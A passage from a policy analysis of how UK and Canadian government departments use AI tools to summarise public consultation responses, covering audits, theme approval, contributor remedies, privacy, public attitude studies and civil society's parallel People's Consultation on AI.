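Canada's ISED did almost the reverse, releasing the public's answers but not the prompts, classification criteria or review procedures it used. It also set a 90% success rate for its pipeline without defining success, which might mean that a reviewer agreed with the category or only that the pipeline returned a valid one. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that readers couldn't tell who, or how many people, had "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent.

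*Consultations on the AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service*, an earlier report by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, disclosed even less about its checks. It states that Microsoft Copilot helped to synthesise online submissions from 2024 and draft parts of the text. It adds that staff then reviewed and fact-checked the text, but fact-checking doesn't involve looking for omissions.

The two countries' disclosures made different checks possible. Canada's data let Mahajan and BetaKit go back to the submissions, but Canadian critics can't tell whether a model or an official dropped the objections to AI in classrooms. ISED could resolve this by releasing its first theme list and the officials' edits, which should contain little personal information. The UK evaluations show that Consult's reviewers had started from its marks, which undermines the claim that it matched human agreement,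 but readers can't search the test submissions for themes that everyone missed.

### Who approves the theme list

With Consult, the policy team signs off the theme list. The best argument for this is the team's expertise, since consultations are full of acronyms and legal terms that a model may misread. The Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023), a study of attitudes to AI, quotes a transport organisation's representative on how carefully such organisations word their submissions: "it usually takes an experienced Government official to know exactly what we're saying."

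However, the same team often wants the policy to go ahead. Some representatives in that study thought that results came out late because of "political interpretation", especially when the results challenged what the department wanted to do. This is only a suspicion, and it concerns delay, not altered findings. But the fracking case shows that officials can fail to report an inconvenient argument even without AI or obvious bad faith. In Canada, ISED was preparing a strategy to promote AI while it wrote the consultation questions, analysed the responses and published the summary.

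Taking the policy team out of the process would lose its expertise. It would be better to let the team add and reword themes freely, but require an analyst outside its management to approve any deletion or merger. That analyst would need to see the submissions behind each theme to judge whether it is really "too specific" or whether the team is using that as an excuse to remove it.

### Who audits the analysis, and who pays

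The Incubator for AI built and evaluated Consult, and the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built and evaluated CAT. According to its web page, the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* was published to foster public trust and demonstrate that the department accurately captures contributors' views. An evaluation with those aims can still be honest, as the blind results show. Developers know their tools best, but when they evaluate them they also choose which comparison to present as the main result.

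Finding someone independent is hard in such a small field. Two outside experts checked the materials for the 2023 study of attitudes, and one was a fellow at the Turing Institute, which later helped build CAT. Journalists and academics are more independent and cost the government nothing, but they choose subjects that interest them and may never look at a consultation on port regulations.

If a department hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. An outside body, such as a national audit office, could instead choose the auditor and the consultations to audit, and part of the savings from using CAT could pay for the work. The Department for Transport estimates that using CAT for all its consultations, about 55 a year, would save £1.5 million to £4 million annually. Five per cent of that, £75,000 to £200,000, would fund five audits a year at £15,000 to £40,000 each.

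An auditor who read 300 random answers to each of six questions without seeing the AI's themes would need about 48 hours at the pace of CAT's users. Even the lower budget should cover that and a check of the change log. The outside body should announce which consultations it will audit only after officials have signed off their theme lists, so that officials can't take care only with the ones they know it will audit.

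### What a contributor can demand

According to DSIT's record, there is no appeals process because Consult makes no decisions. Contributors who want a review have to approach the department that ran the consultation, and departments handle these requests differently. A contributor whose point has gone missing is complaining that the person who decides policy never learned of it, which can happen even though Consult doesn't decide policy itself.

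Contributors can go to court, but that is expensive and usually happens after the decision. A simpler remedy would let them ask which themes the system assigned to their submission and whether the summary includes their point. An official who didn't do the original analysis would reply within a fixed time and correct any omission. If the contributor still disagreed, the official would send the submission itself to the minister with a note of the dispute. Contributors could not use this procedure to demand a change of policy or a quotation in the summary.

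If one in 100 of 20,000 contributors asked for a correction and each request took ten minutes to check, the work would take about 33 hours. The deadline for requests has to fall before the decision so that corrections can still affect it.

Contributors may also demand a way to opt out of having language models process their answers, which Attard-Frost points out Canadians didn't have. A department could offer to have people analyse the submissions of anyone who opts out. If 5% of 20,000 contributors accepted, officials would have to read 1,000 extra answers per question, or about 27 hours' work. A campaign could tell all its supporters to opt out, though, so the department would need to reserve the right to read only a sample of near-identical submissions.

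### Openness and privacy

Publishing submissions can expose the people who wrote them. ISED removed names from its dataset, but Attard-Frost found that it still contained demographic details, descriptions of jobs and employers, and personal anecdotes that could identify someone. Careful redaction would remove the most detail from the rare views that an auditor is looking for. For example, a submission about missing dialysis at a small hospital may identify its writer because few people share the experience.

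Redaction can also prevent outsiders from finding out whose views counted. The US government's comment website withholds organisations' names from its bulk data, so Fan and Yao had to use comment titles to guess which comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) came from organisations. One method put organisations' share at 28.6% and a stricter one put it at 14.4%.

Governments differ on whether to publish comments and identify the people who made them. Aaronson and Moreno chose three countries that published comments for their comparison. They noted that Canada did not, for privacy reasons, so ISED's later release was a notable change. Australia published 447 of its 510 submissions on responsible AI and kept the others confidential. In the American consultation that Aaronson and Moreno studied, 81 people commented anonymously, though some gave a profession, such as "artist", which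 tells readers something about their experience without naming them.

For most consultations, a department could publish organisations' submissions in full and individuals' submissions with their consent, after removing identifying details. An independent auditor would see everything under a confidentiality agreement. Officials should mark where they have removed text from the published data, so that nobody mistakes a redaction for silence on the subject. Contributors need to know all this before they write, and also that an AI tool will process their submissions.

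### What the public said about AI analysis

In July and August 2023, researchers for the Department for Transport's study held three-hour workshops with 71 members of the public in London, Newport and Glasgow. They also interviewed ten people who had written to government or replied to a consultation, and nine representatives of transport organisations. Only 7% of the public regularly used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to a June poll by Thinks Insight & Strategy, the firm that ran the study. Most members of the public in the study were comfortable with AI analysing consultations, partly because they didn't expect a personal reply and because officials would still write the final report. Some worried that civil servants would grow complacent and stop checking properly.

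The organisations had more reservations. Their representatives worried that a model might ignore an important point if only one contributor made it, and wanted a person to consider their submissions "properly". One said they spent a lot of time on submissions in "the hope … that somebody will think about it."

A larger exercise produced similar results for Consult. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* describes 18 sessions with 144 people in May and June 2025. Nesta, a research foundation, paid participants £70 or £90 to spend about three and a half hours watching videos, discussing the tool in small groups and answering questions.

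| Question | Yes or positive | Neutral | No or negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do you feel about Consult being used in public services? | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| Will it benefit the consultation process? | 67% | 22% | 10% |
| Do its benefits outweigh its risks? | 45% | 26% | 28% |
| Are you comfortable with the level of risk? | 42% | 24% | 34% |

When participants chose up to three safeguards, 85% picked human oversight, and more than half picked clear records of why officials had accepted or rejected themes. Participants wanted more human checking on sensitive or local issues, where the tool might miss critical information. More than three-quarters were still concerned about people manipulating the model after hearing how the Incubator planned to prevent it. The Incubator responded by promising to keep human oversight, test the tool against manipulation and try other companies' models.

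These results show what people thought of Consult as Nesta described it. Nesta ran the trial with the Incubator, which checked the video scripts for accuracy and balance. One benefit presented to participants was that Consult captures and categorises every response, whereas people may miss a few. But a submission can be categorised and still lose its main point. The list of seven risks specific to the tool included "accuracy problems" but nothing about missing views. Also, 25% of participants were from the North East of England and 3% were from Scotland. Nesta says that removing human approval of themes would require a new assessment, so the 60% figure doesn't show support for a more automated version.

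### Whether machine reading counts as being heard

In its record, DSIT acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about how to use AI while ensuring that all submissions are "appropriately read and considered". Many members of the public in the two studies felt it was enough for AI to sort the submissions and people to draw the conclusions. The transport organisations, however, took being heard to mean that a knowledgeable person had thought about their argument.

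An official can understand a point made by 5,000 people without reading all 5,000 submissions, but a new point made by one person needs a human reader, because otherwise nobody with authority will have thought about it. Someone who writes about a painful experience may still feel unheard if only a machine read their account, even when the summary includes their point. A department can't fix that by improving the system's recall, but it can be honest that no person read the account.

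In the 2023 study of labels for letters drafted with AI, people preferred one that said a human had "fully checked" the letter. A similar label on a consultation summary would be misleading unless someone had read every submission. Under the earlier plan for 20,000 submissions, an accurate notice would say that software had processed all of them and officials had read about one in 14.

### The People's Consultation on AI

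In Canada, many civil society groups refused to take part in the government's consultation on its AI strategy. *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties coalition ICLMG, reports that more than 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter in October 2025. It lists their objections: an expert task force dominated by industry, a 30-day limit, questions that favoured economic benefits, and the use of AI instead of officials to assess the answers. The boycott was therefore about more than AI analysis. Some critics took part anyway, including the digital rights group OpenMedia, whose submission criticised the process.

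The groups then ran their own People's Consultation on AI from January to March 2026. They offered guides for people with different levels of knowledge and encouraged communities to hold local discussions and write submissions together. Future of Good's *People’s Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that contributors raised job losses, human rights assessments for public sector AI and the use of AI in policing and immigration. A group of parents in Vancouver objected that public debate treated AI as inevitable. Their objection is close to the view missing from ISED's summary on education.

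The organisers published the submissions and sent them to ministers on 30 March. In their covering letter, they explained that these views were absent from the official consultation because of protest and a lack of capacity, and asked the government to acknowledge receipt, "if possible". Marita (2026), a participant, forwarded the letter to a mailing list.

The People's Consultation can't show what most Canadians think, because it received 65 submissions, while the government's exercise had more than 11,300 participants. Contributors to both chose to take part, and ISED reports that 35% of those in the official consultation came from technology and cybersecurity. But the People's Consultation does show that every check of an AI summary against the submissions has a limit, because even a perfect audit of ISED's data would find nothing from people who didn't take part.

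ISED allowed more time for its next AI consultation, on transparency. According to ISED's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), it ran for two months from 23 July and came with a discussion paper. The argument over who gets heard has continued. In October, AI by All published an open letter, *Canada’s National AI Council Must Include Civil Society*, asking for permanent seats on the prime minister's new advisory council.

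### Being summarised and being heeded

A government can summarise an argument accurately and then ignore it. Fan and Yao studied what happens after agencies receive comments by dividing EPA rules into individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty. Software and a language model extracted 12,243 obligations from the proposed rules in 29 rulemakings. A model then matched 70,075 comments to the obligations they discussed, and the researchers compared the proposed and final wording. They checked samples by hand without seeing the software's labels.

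The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had discussed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. This gap may not reflect responsiveness, because the rules that attracted many comments may have changed more overall. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 54% higher for heavily discussed obligations, but the margin of error ran from 17% lower to almost three times as high. Commenters had discussed only 5.6% of all obligations, so most revisions were to requirements that nobody had mentioned. A change in the text is therefore weak evidence that a comment caused it.

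Fan and Yao also looked at whether revisions changed what companies had to do or only the wording. Their text-similarity software labelled 58 of 116 heavily discussed obligations as wording changes. After reading them, the researchers kept only 15 in that group, because a small edit can alter a legal duty while barely changing the similarity score.

Organisations supplied most of the comments on 13 of those 15 obligations, but on only 57 of the 100 that changed in substance. This doesn't show that the EPA favours individuals, because the pattern was inconclusive within the same rulemaking and depends on guesses about which commenters were organisations. Under the stricter method of identifying them, organisations were in the majority on only four of 111 obligations. Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality they can see arises earlier, because not everyone has the resources to find the relevant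 requirement and argue about it.

Officials can reduce that disadvantage. A dialysis patient may describe losing a treatment slot without knowing which clause of the bus contract sets arrival times, but the person reviewing the theme can link the complaint to the clause. The council could then publish a table listing each theme, the part of the proposal it affects, what changed and why. If the council kept the booked minibuses because the hospital had agreed to hold slots for late patients, patients could check with the hospital and challenge the decision if there was no such agreement.
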